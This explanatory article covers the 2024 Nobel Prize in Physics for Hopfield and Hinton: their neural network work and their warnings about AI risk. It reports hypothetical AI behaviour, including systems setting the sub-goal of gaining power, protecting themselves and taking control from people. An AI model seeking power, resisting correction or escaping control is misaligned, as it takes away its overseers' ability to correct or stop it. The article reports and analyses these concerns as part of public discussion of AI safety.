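# The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and its laureates' warnings about AI risk

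## The two laureates and what they had said about AI risk before the prize

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield, a physicist at Princeton University, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, for work on artificial neural networks that they began in the 1980s. Neural networks are the kind of program behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Both men used the attention that came with the prize to warn about where AI might lead, and campaigners, journalists and politicians have cited the two "Nobel laureates" ever since. How much the prize did for their warnings depends on how well known those warnings already were. Hinton's were widely known by October 2024, but few people had noticed that Hopfield had signed one.

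### The prize and the work behind it

Under Alfred Nobel's will, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards the physics prize for the most important discovery or invention in physics. According to the Academy's *The nomination and decision process*, the procedure takes about a year. Thousands of professors and other scholars receive invitations to nominate candidates. The Nobel Committee for Physics, usually five members of the Academy plus a few co-opted ones, investigates the candidates with the help of outside experts and makes a proposal. The Academy's physicists discuss it and may ask for changes, and the Academy's members vote in early October. The criterion did not require the committee to consider the candidates' views on AI risk, and because nominations and deliberations stay secret for fifty years, outsiders cannot find out before the 2070s whether it discussed those views.

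The 2024 vote took place on 8 October. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) says Hopfield and Hinton won "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" and split 11 million Swedish kronor equally. Science News reported in *The discovery of tools key to machine learning* (2024) that the choice surprised many people because they thought of such work as computer science. Whether it counts as physics remains in dispute.

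A neural network consists of nodes, which hold values, and connections between them, which vary in strength. Training a network means adjusting those strengths. Hopfield's 1982 network is a memory that can recall a stored picture from an incomplete one. Every node is connected to every other and holds a 0 or a 1, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture. Hopfield described the state of the whole network with a single number, its energy, an idea he borrowed from the physics of magnetic materials, where each atom acts as a tiny magnet on its neighbours. To store a picture, the user sets the connections so that the picture has low energy. To recall it, the user loads a blurred or partial version, and the network goes through the nodes one at a time, flipping a value whenever that lowers the energy. When no flip lowers it further, the network has usually reached the stored picture most like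 the input. Hopfield compared this to a ball rolling into the nearest valley of a landscape, which can have several valleys, just as a network can store several pictures. His first version had 30 nodes and 435 connections, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), and his computer could not handle 100 nodes, whereas large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

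Hinton and his colleague Terrence Sejnowski started from Hopfield's network and published the Boltzmann machine in 1985. A Hopfield network retrieves patterns stored in it, while a Boltzmann machine learns what a set of examples has in common. Its visible nodes take in the data, and it usually also has a layer of hidden nodes that do not. The machine operates partly by chance, using an equation by the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann that gives each possible pattern a probability based on its energy, with lower energy meaning higher probability. Training adjusts the connections until the examples are as probable as possible when the machine runs by itself. The trained machine can sort an unfamiliar case into the right category. It can also produce new patterns that resemble the examples without copying them, which makes it an early generative model. The original version was slow.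 In 2006 Hinton and three colleagues found that a stack of Boltzmann machines could give a larger network a good starting point for its training, which helped set off the boom in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

### What the warnings are about

The two laureates did not always warn about the same danger from AI. One danger is misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends. For example, a scammer might clone a person's voice from a short recording and call the family with a fake ransom demand. The software in this case does what the scammer wants.

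Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems more capable than they are. In a May 2023 interview for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton gave the example of Vladimir Putin letting robots set their own sub-goals, the intermediate steps towards a task. The robots might then set the sub-goal "I need to get more power", since power helps with almost any task. The example begins as misuse and ends as loss of control, so the two risks can overlap.

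Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the most capable people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A single system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers, diagnosticians and military planners at their own work would qualify, unlike a chess program that beats every grandmaster.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all people, for instance through a virus that someone designs with its help. "Existential" risk also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so a speaker who uses that word is not necessarily predicting that everyone will die.

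### Hinton: a famous warning

Before the Nobel Prize, Hinton had already shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. The Nobel was specifically for the Boltzmann machine, according to QUT, an Australian university.

Hinton's alarm about machines taking over was fairly new. In a 2021 speech to graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN later reported, he called lethal autonomous weapons "much more terrifying than the prospect of robots taking over", which he said was "a very long way off". Two years later he told *MIT Technology Review*, "I have suddenly switched my views". In those remarks, which Fortune (2023) repeated, he said machines were close to human intelligence and would go well beyond it. Part of his reason was that many copies of one model can each learn something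 different and share it instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out.

On 1 May 2023 Hinton confirmed that he had resigned from Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He also told the BBC that he was 75 and it was time to retire.

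The news spread worldwide within days. CNN's report ran on the website of a Boston television station and in Pakistan's *Daily Times*. Lazarus (2023), in the *Spectator* article *The godfather of AI*, reported that Hinton now believed AI could wipe out humanity. At a conference two days after the *New York Times* broke the story, Hinton said "I'm sounding the alarm", and MIT Sloan, the business school, reported that he saw AI as a fairly imminent "existential threat". By that Friday he had told Reuters, in *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), that AI might be a more urgent danger than climate change. The Decoder (2023), citing the *Guardian*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House had contacted him after he resigned. A week after the announcement, Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*,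 noted that the rapper Snoop Dogg had also picked up the warning. Later that year the *New Yorker* devoted an issue to AI, with a profile of Hinton "at the very center of it", according to the radio host who introduced WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*.

He thought a pause in AI development was "utterly unrealistic" because China would carry on if the United States stopped. In the short term, he expected AI to bring far more benefit than harm. He proposed continuing to develop it while spending comparable resources on making it safe, though he admitted he was not sure a solution existed.

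On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. His name comes first on the list of signatories. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Signing it therefore did not commit anyone to a view on how extinction would come about, how likely it was or what governments should do. Bengio, who also signed, separately described some mechanisms in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. He discussed systems that adopt harmful sub-goals of their own, and others that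 come under something like evolutionary pressure to protect themselves.

Hinton had been warning the public about extinction for some seventeen months before he won the prize, and pollsters had already begun asking people about the idea. Evidence that the prize had an effect would therefore be a change in how often, how prominently or how respectfully journalists reported his warnings, or in how many people believed him. A headline from October 2024 in which Hinton warns of AI taking over is not, by itself, evidence of such a change.

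### Hopfield: one name on a long list

Hopfield's public record on AI risk before the prize consists of his signature on *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. Work on existing systems could continue.

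The letter gave several reasons for a pause. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with "propaganda and untruth", automate away all jobs, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". Someone who cared about only one of these could sign in good conscience. Critics thought combining them did harm. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the letter fed hype about AI and would make existing harms harder to address, and the linguist Emily Bender said the danger was the concentration of power in human hands. Andrew Ng, another deep-learning pioneer, called the pause itself "a terrible idea" that would hold back useful applications.

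Three news articles about the letter named prominent signatories but did not mention Hopfield. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, named seven for *Fortune*, including Musk and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. For *Time*, Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, named Musk, Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a few others. The BBC, looking back in May, mentioned Musk and Bengio. In the signatory list that the trade publication EMSNow reprinted in *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, Hopfield appears eleven places below Musk, as "inventor of associative neural networks". Three articles are a small sample, and the first two came out on 29 March, perhaps before Hopfield had signed. They do fit the findings of Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT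 students who looked at the signatories as a group. In *Why They're Worried*, they observed that the public had taken in the opinions of only a few, such as Musk and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and that almost nobody had paid attention to the rest.

Their interviews also show that people signed the letter for different reasons. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Hardly any had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he wanted tech leaders to say in public that AI was too important to leave to the market. Others hoped to alert regulators or give companies an excuse for caution. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot establish what Hopfield believed.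 His signature is good evidence that he wanted AI development to slow down, but the interviews show why it is poor evidence that he expected human extinction.

Hopfield's signature itself needed confirming, because anyone could add a name to the list. The name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared for a time and then vanished, and Perrigo could not establish that every signature was genuine. Two days after the prize, Aguirre (2024), in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, congratulated both laureates on behalf of the institute and confirmed that Hopfield had signed in March 2023.

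Hopfield was well known among scientists. He had been president of the American Physical Society, and in 2023 a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was named after his network. He opened it with a talk, *Introductory words on Hopfield Networks* (2023). His fame came from his research, and it did not make his signature on the 2023 letter news outside the field. After the Academy announced the prize, Gizmodo described him as "one of the most notable signatories" of the letter.

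## 8 October 2024: the first statements as laureates

Neither laureate was at home when the news came. Hinton was in what he called a cheap hotel in California, with no internet and a poor telephone line, and had planned an MRI scan for that day. Hopfield, then 91, was staying in a thatched cottage in England. He and his wife went out for a flu shot and a coffee and came back to a flood of e-mails, according to Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). Both men then spoke to journalists by telephone or video. Most of what they said about the dangers of AI came in reply to questions, some of which referred to Hinton's earlier warnings.

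### The announcement in Stockholm

Ellen Moons, a professor at Karlstad University who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, spoke about risk at the announcement. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences press release, she had mentioned only benefits, such as developing new materials. At the press conference, she first cited another benefit, faster and more reliable decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis. She then acknowledged that the rapid development of machine learning had "raised concerns about our future", according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded for Breakthroughs in Machine Learning* (2024), and said that humans were collectively responsible for using it safely and ethically. It is unclear whether she had planned to bring this up. DW presented the remark as part of her praise for the laureates, while a Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2024) presented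 it as her answer to a question.

Her words were about how people use AI, so they apply more to misuse than to loss of control. A duty to use AI well does not help much once the AI has stopped doing what its users want. Hinton, who joined the press conference by telephone, talked mainly about loss of control.

It was about 3 a.m. where Hinton was, according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024). He compared the coming influence of AI to that of the Industrial Revolution, except that AI would exceed people in intellectual ability instead of physical strength. He expected much of this to be wonderful, and the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) lists health care and productivity at work among his examples. The comparison has a limit, because a steam engine's operator still decides what it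 does even though the engine is stronger. Hinton said people have no experience of living with things smarter than themselves, and he worried in particular about "the threat of these things getting out of control".

Hinton also distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt over doing something you knew you shouldn't do, and regret over a decision you would make again in the same circumstances, even though it may turn out badly. He said he had the second kind, because the overall result of his work might be "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control".

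Hinton still used AI himself. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that he told the press conference he asked GPT-4 whenever he wanted to know something. He did not totally trust it, because it can hallucinate, or make things up, and he called it "a not very good expert" on almost everything. The takeover he feared would come from later, more capable systems.

### The interview with the Nobel Prize website

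Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, reached Hinton the same night. Smith asked what needed to be done to allay the fears that Hinton and others had expressed. According to the website's transcript, Hinton said that everybody knows they need to stop burning carbon to deal with climate change, but the political will is missing and large companies making big profits are unwilling to do it. With AI, he said, people have much less idea of what will happen or what to do about it, and he wished he had a simple recipe but did not.

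In May 2023 Hinton had compared climate change and AI by how urgent they were, but this time he compared them by how well people understood the solution. He said that humanity was at a kind of fork in its history and needed to find out within a few years whether there was any way to deal with the "existential threat" of AI taking over. In the meantime, he said, governments could compel the largest companies to put far more resources into safety research, so that a company like OpenAI could not put it "on the back burner". In Hinton's account, profit thus delays a known remedy for climate change and could delay the search for a remedy for the AI threat.

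Smith then asked about Asilomar, the conference centre in California where biologists met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Hinton thought it was a good model and was impressed that the scientists had reached agreement. But he expected AI to be a lot harder, because it has many more practical applications than cloning and the other techniques the biologists were trying to control. He did not say why this matters, but presumably companies and governments stand to lose more from limits on a technology with more uses.

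The website's introduction to the interview does not quite match the transcript. According to the introduction, Hinton hoped the award might make people "take the fears he voices more seriously". In the interview, Smith suggested that Hinton was afraid partly because he thought large language models were much closer to understanding than many people say, and asked whether the Nobel Prize would make a difference "in this area". Hinton said it would, and hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". When Smith asked whether he worried that people did not take him seriously, Hinton talked about linguistics. He said Noam Chomsky's followers thought it was complete nonsense to say that language models understand anything, and he thought they were wrong.

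The two hopes are related, because people who think a chatbot strings words together without understanding them have less reason to fear that its successors will outwit them. Convincing them that chatbots do understand would therefore help Hinton convince them of the risk, and whoever wrote the introduction may have had this in mind. But Hinton did not make the connection in his answer, and a person could agree with him about language and still think that people will keep control of AI. The interview is good evidence that he expected the prize to help him in a scientific dispute, but weaker evidence that he saw it on the first day as a way to promote his warnings.

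### Hinton's press conference in Toronto

Hinton spent much of the day giving interviews from his hotel room. At one point he was switching between the *New York Times* and the BBC, according to the University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. He told the *Globe and Mail* that AI's development was "never going to be stopped" because it would do so much good, in health care for instance. He said the real question was whether people could keep it safe. He had taken a similar position in 2023, when he called a pause unrealistic.

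The University of Toronto held an online press conference that evening. Hinton said there that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety, and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities those researchers need, according to the university's *In his words* (2024). He had given young researchers the same advice in a 46-minute video for the university the year before.

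Hinton's demand for computing facilities differs a little from what he had told Smith. Experiments on the most capable AI systems need very expensive computers, most of which belong to the companies that build the systems. If a government only makes a company spend more on safety research, the company can keep the work in-house and choose the questions, whereas if it has to provide computing facilities, outside researchers could use them to study questions the company would prefer to leave alone. Hinton did not say whether he meant the facilities to be for outside researchers, how much computing he wanted or which law would require it.

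He said that quite a few good researchers believed AI would become more intelligent than people sometime in the next 20 years. According to an AFP report published by CGTN as *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024), he pointed out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He wanted more research urgently because nobody knew how to avoid every catastrophic scenario.

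Before any of this, little more than a minute after he began speaking, Hinton was thanking his mentors and students when he said, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He added that he had better leave it there. The student was Ilya Sutskever, who had worked with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky in 2012 on AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier programs. In November 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member of the non-profit that controlled the company, joined three other directors in dismissing Altman as chief executive. *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Sutskever quickly regretted his part in it and that Altman was back within days.

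When a journalist later asked Hinton to explain, he said that over time Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which he thought was unfortunate. Hetzner quotes no examples from Hinton but adds, as supporting background, that the former leader of a safety team at OpenAI had accused Altman of starving the team of resources, and that Altman was trying to end the company's non-profit status. Hetzner asked OpenAI for comment.

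Hinton's complaint about Altman helps explain why Hinton wanted governments to force companies to act. If he believed that the head of a leading AI company put profits first, he had little reason to expect the company to fund enough safety research voluntarily.

### Did the committee honour Hinton's warnings?

The Canadian technology news site BetaKit asked Hinton how he reconciled the award with speaking out about the dangers of AI. He replied that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, according to BetaKit's *'AI godfather' Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). If that were true, the prize would partly be an endorsement of his warnings by some of the world's most respected physicists.

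The committee's documents do not support it. The official citation is for "discoveries and inventions". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the committee's long explanation of the award for scientists, describes the history of neural networks, each laureate's contributions and how physicists use the technology, for example in the search for the Higgs boson. The committee touched on the dangers only at the very end, and indirectly. It called neural networks a new item in humanity's toolbox, "which we can choose to use for good purposes", and wrote that their future depends on how people choose to use them. The document does not mention Hinton's resignation from Google, his public warnings or the risk that people might lose control of AI.

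The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published a shorter background text for general readers, with Moons and three other committee members as science editors. Its only mention of the subject is a clause about a "wide-ranging discussion on the ethical issues" surrounding the technology. The clause doesn't mention either laureate.

BetaKit paraphrased this part of Hinton's answer, so his exact words are unknown. He may have been thinking of Moons's remarks that morning, in which she acknowledged the concerns about AI without crediting him for raising them, or the reporter may have shortened a more careful answer. The University of Toronto collected a comment to reporters in which Hinton said he was pleased the committee had recognised "huge progress in the area of artificial neural networks". That comment, unlike the paraphrase, matches the documents. BetaKit nevertheless repeated its paraphrase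 in December. The committee's secret papers might one day show that its members discussed his advocacy, but it would still not be one of the stated reasons for the prize.

### Hopfield's argument at Princeton

Hopfield held his press conference in the afternoon, before Hinton's in Toronto. About 350 people gathered in an auditorium at Princeton, and Hopfield appeared by video on two large screens. He mainly wanted to talk about basic research. He argued that new technologies depend on work that scientists did much earlier out of curiosity, and that universities should support projects that might fail completely. According to Tomlinson (2024), in *John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics for Work on Artificial Neural Networks*, a reporter asked about AI, mentioning that Hinton had been outspoken about the dangers of unregulated AI. Hopfield's signature on the 2023 pause letter had shown only that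 he was concerned, and he now explained why in a long answer.

Hopfield's argument begins with the fact, familiar to physicists, that many simple parts acting on one another may together behave in ways that none of them do alone. A piece of iron, for example, has regions in which all the atoms point the same way, which a single atom cannot have. Hopfield said that a large and complex system can have properties that "you can't possibly intuit" from its elementary parts. He added that such a system contains "some new physics", as Gilpin (2024) reported in *PU's John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics*.

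Hopfield said that the builder of such a system may understand every part, and may have seen how a few of them behave together, without knowing how the system will behave with all the interactions present. The builder therefore cannot be sure whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". Hopfield was describing modern AI systems, which seemed to him "absolute marvels" that nobody understood well enough to know their limits. As a physicist, he found this very unnerving.

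His own 1982 network shows how the first step works. Each node *i* has a value *s*ᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and the connection between nodes *i* and *j* has a strength *w*ᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. When it is a node's turn to update, it adds up the signals from all the other nodes:

*h*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ (over all *j* other than *i*)

It takes the value 1 if this sum is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The energy of the whole network is

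*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ (counting each pair of nodes once)

If a node switches from 0 to 1, the energy changes by −*h*ᵢ, and since the node only does this when *h*ᵢ is positive, the energy falls. If it switches from 1 to 0, the energy changes by +*h*ᵢ, which is then zero or negative. The energy therefore never rises, so the network ends up in a valley. The network stores the memory as a whole, and no single node holds a memory or any information about valleys.

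The same equations also give a small example of an unwanted property, though Hopfield did not use it that day. Suppose a network of four nodes stores one picture, 1100. The usual storage rule gives two nodes a connection of +1 if they match in the picture and −1 if they differ. The picture is stable because the first two nodes keep each other on (each has a sum of +1) and keep the other two off (each has a sum of −2). Its negative, 0011, was never stored, but it is stable for the same reason and has the same energy, −1.

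With four nodes this is harmless and easy to find, because there are only 16 possible states to check by hand. Hopfield's first network had 30 nodes, which gives more than a billion possible states. But people can learn a great deal about such networks without checking every state. Physicists later used the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, to calculate how much a Hopfield network can store. Hopfield showed that its collective behaviour persists when the nodes can take values between 0 and 1. Collective properties can therefore be understood, and his complaint about modern AI was that nobody yet understood it nearly this well.

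One strength of the argument is that it does not depend on AI being more intelligent than people or wanting anything. But resting on so few assumptions also limits what it can show. The same reasoning applies to any large and complicated system, and a surprising collective property may be useful, as the memory in Hopfield's network was. The argument is a good reason to look for hidden dangers in AI, but it does not establish how likely they are, and Hopfield did not try to estimate this in his reported remarks.

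### "Ice-nine" and gene editing

Hopfield brought up "ice-nine", from Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*, to show how bad an unwanted property could be. In the book, a scientist devises ice-nine to help soldiers deal with mud. It is a form of ice that stays solid at ordinary temperatures and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine. It eventually gets into the sea and freezes the world's oceans.

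The example suits a physicist's argument because ice-nine consists of ordinary water molecules, and its danger comes entirely from their new arrangement. It also illustrates Hopfield's worry about limits, since the freezing that dries out a muddy field does not stop at the field's edge. However, the inventor in the novel has a fairly good idea of what his crystal would do to water, so the story is more about failing to contain a known danger than about a hidden one. Because it is fiction, it can make the idea vivid but is not evidence that anything similar will happen with AI.

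Hopfield also mentioned George Orwell's *1984* and said he was "worried about a world of control". This sounds like a worry about misuse, since in the novel people use technology to control others. But in AFP's version, he then worried about anything that says it is faster and bigger than you are and asks whether you can live with it peacefully. Tomlinson's fuller version includes the words "and I can also run you", which bring the remark much closer to a worry about AI taking charge of people. Hopfield said "I don't know" and "I worry", and did not claim that this would happen.

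Hopfield also compared AI with nuclear physics and biological engineering, technologies he had watched develop during his life and which he said could both do good and harm. According to Princeton's account, he saw AI in the position gene editing had been in a few decades earlier, when he was one of the scientists who drew up ethical guardrails for it. Hinton had discussed much the same precedent with Smith, but had been less confident that it would work for AI.

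### Understanding or control

Hopfield also spoke to Adam Smith that day, from the cottage in Selborne, according to Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024). *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Skuse, 2024) quotes his comment on Hinton's fears: "I share his worries." Hopfield explained that you always worry when something looks very powerful and you do not understand why. For him, this meant not knowing how to control it, or even "if control is an issue", though Hinton was already convinced that it was.

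The two men also asked for different things. Hopfield told the Princeton audience that he would strongly advocate understanding as "an essential need of the field", and that he thought Hinton would too. AFP reported that both had called for a deeper understanding of how AI systems work. It was reasonable to guess that Hinton agreed, but he himself asked that day for research on how people can keep control.

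Research on understanding AI and research on controlling it overlap, since a machine is easier to control if you know how it works. But either can succeed without the other. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and seismologists understand a good deal about earthquakes but cannot stop them. Similarly, engineers might find a reliable way to shut down an AI system they do not understand, or they might understand a system well enough to see that it is dangerous and still have no way to restrain it.

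Hopfield and Hinton also differed on who should act. Hopfield appealed to researchers and cited a precedent in which scientists had set the limits. In the remarks that journalists and the university reported, he did not ask governments for anything or repeat the pause letter's call for a moratorium. Hinton admired what the biologists had achieved at Asilomar, but he wanted governments to force the companies to pay for safety research and hand over computing facilities.

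## Nobel Week in December 2024: interviews, lectures and the banquet speech

In October the laureates had answered reporters' questions within hours of hearing the news. Hinton then had two months to decide what to say before they reached Stockholm for Nobel Week, the days of interviews, lectures and ceremonies around 10 December. He talked about AI risk in nearly every appearance. Hopfield made fewer, and his lecture was about other subjects.

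On 4 December, before the official programme began, Hinton answered questions at an event for companies and researchers, according to its host, AI Sweden (2024), an organisation that promotes the use of AI in Sweden. He said regulators had to press the largest AI laboratories to invest more in safety. He also complained that journalists lump different kinds of risk together, and he spent much of the following week trying to distinguish between them.

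### The recorded interview of 6 December

Hinton gave his fullest account of the dangers in a filmed interview for the Nobel Prize website, which published it as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). When asked about the greatest risks of AI, he talked for almost six minutes, according to the website's timings.

Hinton began with the short-term risks, which he said were mainly about misuse, with people still in charge. He said AI would make some people rich and put others out of work, and that fake videos were already corrupting elections. Phishing attacks, which use e-mails to trick people into giving away passwords, had risen by 1,200 per cent the year before, he said, probably largely because criminals were using large language models to write better messages. He gave no source for the figure, and a rise in attacks does not show what caused it. He also expected that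 it would soon be fairly easy to design something like Covid with AI, so that one "crazy person" could cause endless chaos.

Hinton's short-term group of risks is wider than misuse because it includes job losses. An employer who replaces staff with software, unlike a typical scammer, is using it as its makers intended. Hinton sorted the risks by when they would arrive and whether people would still be in control.

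He thought companies were making several of these risks worse by releasing the weights of their large models, which he called "crazy". The weights are the strengths of a network's connections after training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples they choose). A company that sells access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer who uses it to plan an attack, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Hinton did not discuss the case for releasing weights. Having them lets outside researchers examine a model much more closely, and Hopfield had called for that kind of understanding in October.

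Hinton worried less about discrimination than other people did. His example was a model that helps decide which prisoners get parole. If it learns from past decisions that favoured white prisoners, it will favour them too. But its owner can freeze the weights so that the model stops changing, then measure the bias, for instance by submitting the same file twice with only the prisoner's race changed. People are harder to test because they behave better when they know someone is watching. Hinton called this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. He thought the goal should be systems much less biased than the ones they replace, because he considered eliminating bias entirely unrealistic.

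He then turned to the long-term risk that AI might take over. He said leading researchers almost all agreed that AI would become more intelligent than people, but disagreed about when, and that nobody knew what would happen after that. He called anyone who says it will all be fine "crazy", and said the same of anyone who thinks a takeover is inevitable.

Hinton's case for research rests on this uncertainty. Research would be unnecessary if people were sure to stay in control of AI, and pointless if they were sure to lose it. Deciding how much to spend also requires an argument that the chance of losing control is large enough to matter. On that question, Hinton repeated his point from October that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he knew was a baby controlling its mother, and he said evolution had needed a lot of work to bring that about.

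Hinton responded to the belief that AI will be safe because its makers can build in controls by saying that a neural network is not a computer program in the usual sense. People write a program that tells the network how to learn, but the network then extracts its structure from data. He compared the makers to parents, who can reward and punish a child but mostly influence it by example. Yet companies trained their chatbots on all the text they could get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read. The comparison suggests choosing training data more carefully. It also assumes that a system that has learned to imitate good behaviour will continue to do so once it is more capable than its teachers, which is in doubt.

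The interviewer asked how much time was left, and Hinton guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years. He said it might take much longer and could just possibly happen a bit sooner. Then he remembered that this had been his guess a year earlier and changed it to "between four and 19 years", which kept the calendar dates the same, roughly 2028 to 2043. He gave some of his reasons at the AI Sweden event, where he said nothing crucial was missing for human-level AI. He said that if developers ran out of training data, their systems could generate more by reasoning, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself.

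The 50 per cent is the chance that such an AI will exist. In the interview, Hinton gave no probability for AI taking over or for everyone dying.

Near the end, he said he wished he had been concerned about the "existential threat" sooner, but he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off. (As late as 2021, he had told graduates in Bombay that a robot takeover was very distant.) He added that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had already implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would be the end of humanity.

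Hinton also talked about having been right about neural networks when almost everyone in computer science thought they were nonsense. He compared this to the history of continental drift, which geologists dismissed for decades. He advised young researchers to hold on to an unpopular idea until they had worked out why it was wrong, but warned that most such ideas are wrong. His warning suggests some caution about treating his success with neural networks as a reason to trust him about AI risk.

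### The press conference of 7 December

The official guide, *Nobel Week 2024 information for media* (2024), lists a joint press conference for the physics, chemistry and economics laureates at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences at 9:30 the next morning. Hopfield did not attend (Asia Business Daily, 2024), so he made no statement there. The other laureate who spoke at length about AI was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He and his colleague John Jumper had won half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

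When a reporter asked whether superhuman AI was possible, Hinton said yes, and that people in the field had always believed it would come. He had once expected it to take much longer, but now thought superintelligence could arrive in five to 20 years, and that humanity might have to "worry seriously about how we stay in control", according to a Canadian Press story published by CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thought of AI safety sooner* (2024). Neither report mentions that he had given the same range a probability of 50 per cent when he spoke to the Nobel Prize website the day before. Without that figure, a reader could easily take the range as a much more confident forecast that superintelligence will exist within 20 years.

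Hassabis broadly agreed with him. He had gone into AI to build tools for science and expected them to help with disease, energy and climate, but he said AI would be among the most powerful technologies people had ever developed and that its risks had to be taken very seriously. According to TubeGraph, a website with machine-written summaries of videos, he also suggested that superintelligence might be only ten years away. This does not appear in the news reports, so the evidence for it is weak.

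Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company, shared Hinton's concern, at least broadly. He had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so his agreement is not evidence that the prize changed anyone's mind.

When discussing regulation, Hinton brought up lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time, and predicted, "There isn't going to be any regulation there." He pointed out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses and that governments do not want to regulate themselves while the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel are in an arms race. Hassabis wanted "fast and nimble regulations" that would build on existing rules in areas such as health care and transport and then adapt as the technology changed. AFP summed this up as a call for strong regulation, in a report that GMA News ran as *Nobel laureates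 urge strong AI regulation*. Neither man uses the word "strong" in the quotations. Hinton was making a prediction about one area, and Hassabis was mostly saying how hard it was to get the rules right.

AFP also reported that Hinton wished he had "thought about safety earlier", which it explained as a reference to the arms race. The Canadian Press quoted more of the sentence. In its version, Hinton says it was perhaps unfortunate that "we're going to get superintelligence faster than I thought", and then immediately says he wishes he had thought about safety earlier. His regret was therefore about superintelligence, as it had been in the interview the day before. AFP had linked it to weapons instead of loss of control, the kind of mix-up Hinton had complained about at AI Sweden three days earlier.

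He said he felt no guilt about his research and would do the same again in the same circumstances, much as he had said in October.

### The Nobel lectures of 8 December

A Nobel lecture is about the work that won the prize, and neither laureate used his to warn about AI. *Nobel Prize lectures in physics 2024* (2024) lists a single 80-minute slot for both men, on the Sunday morning at Stockholm University.

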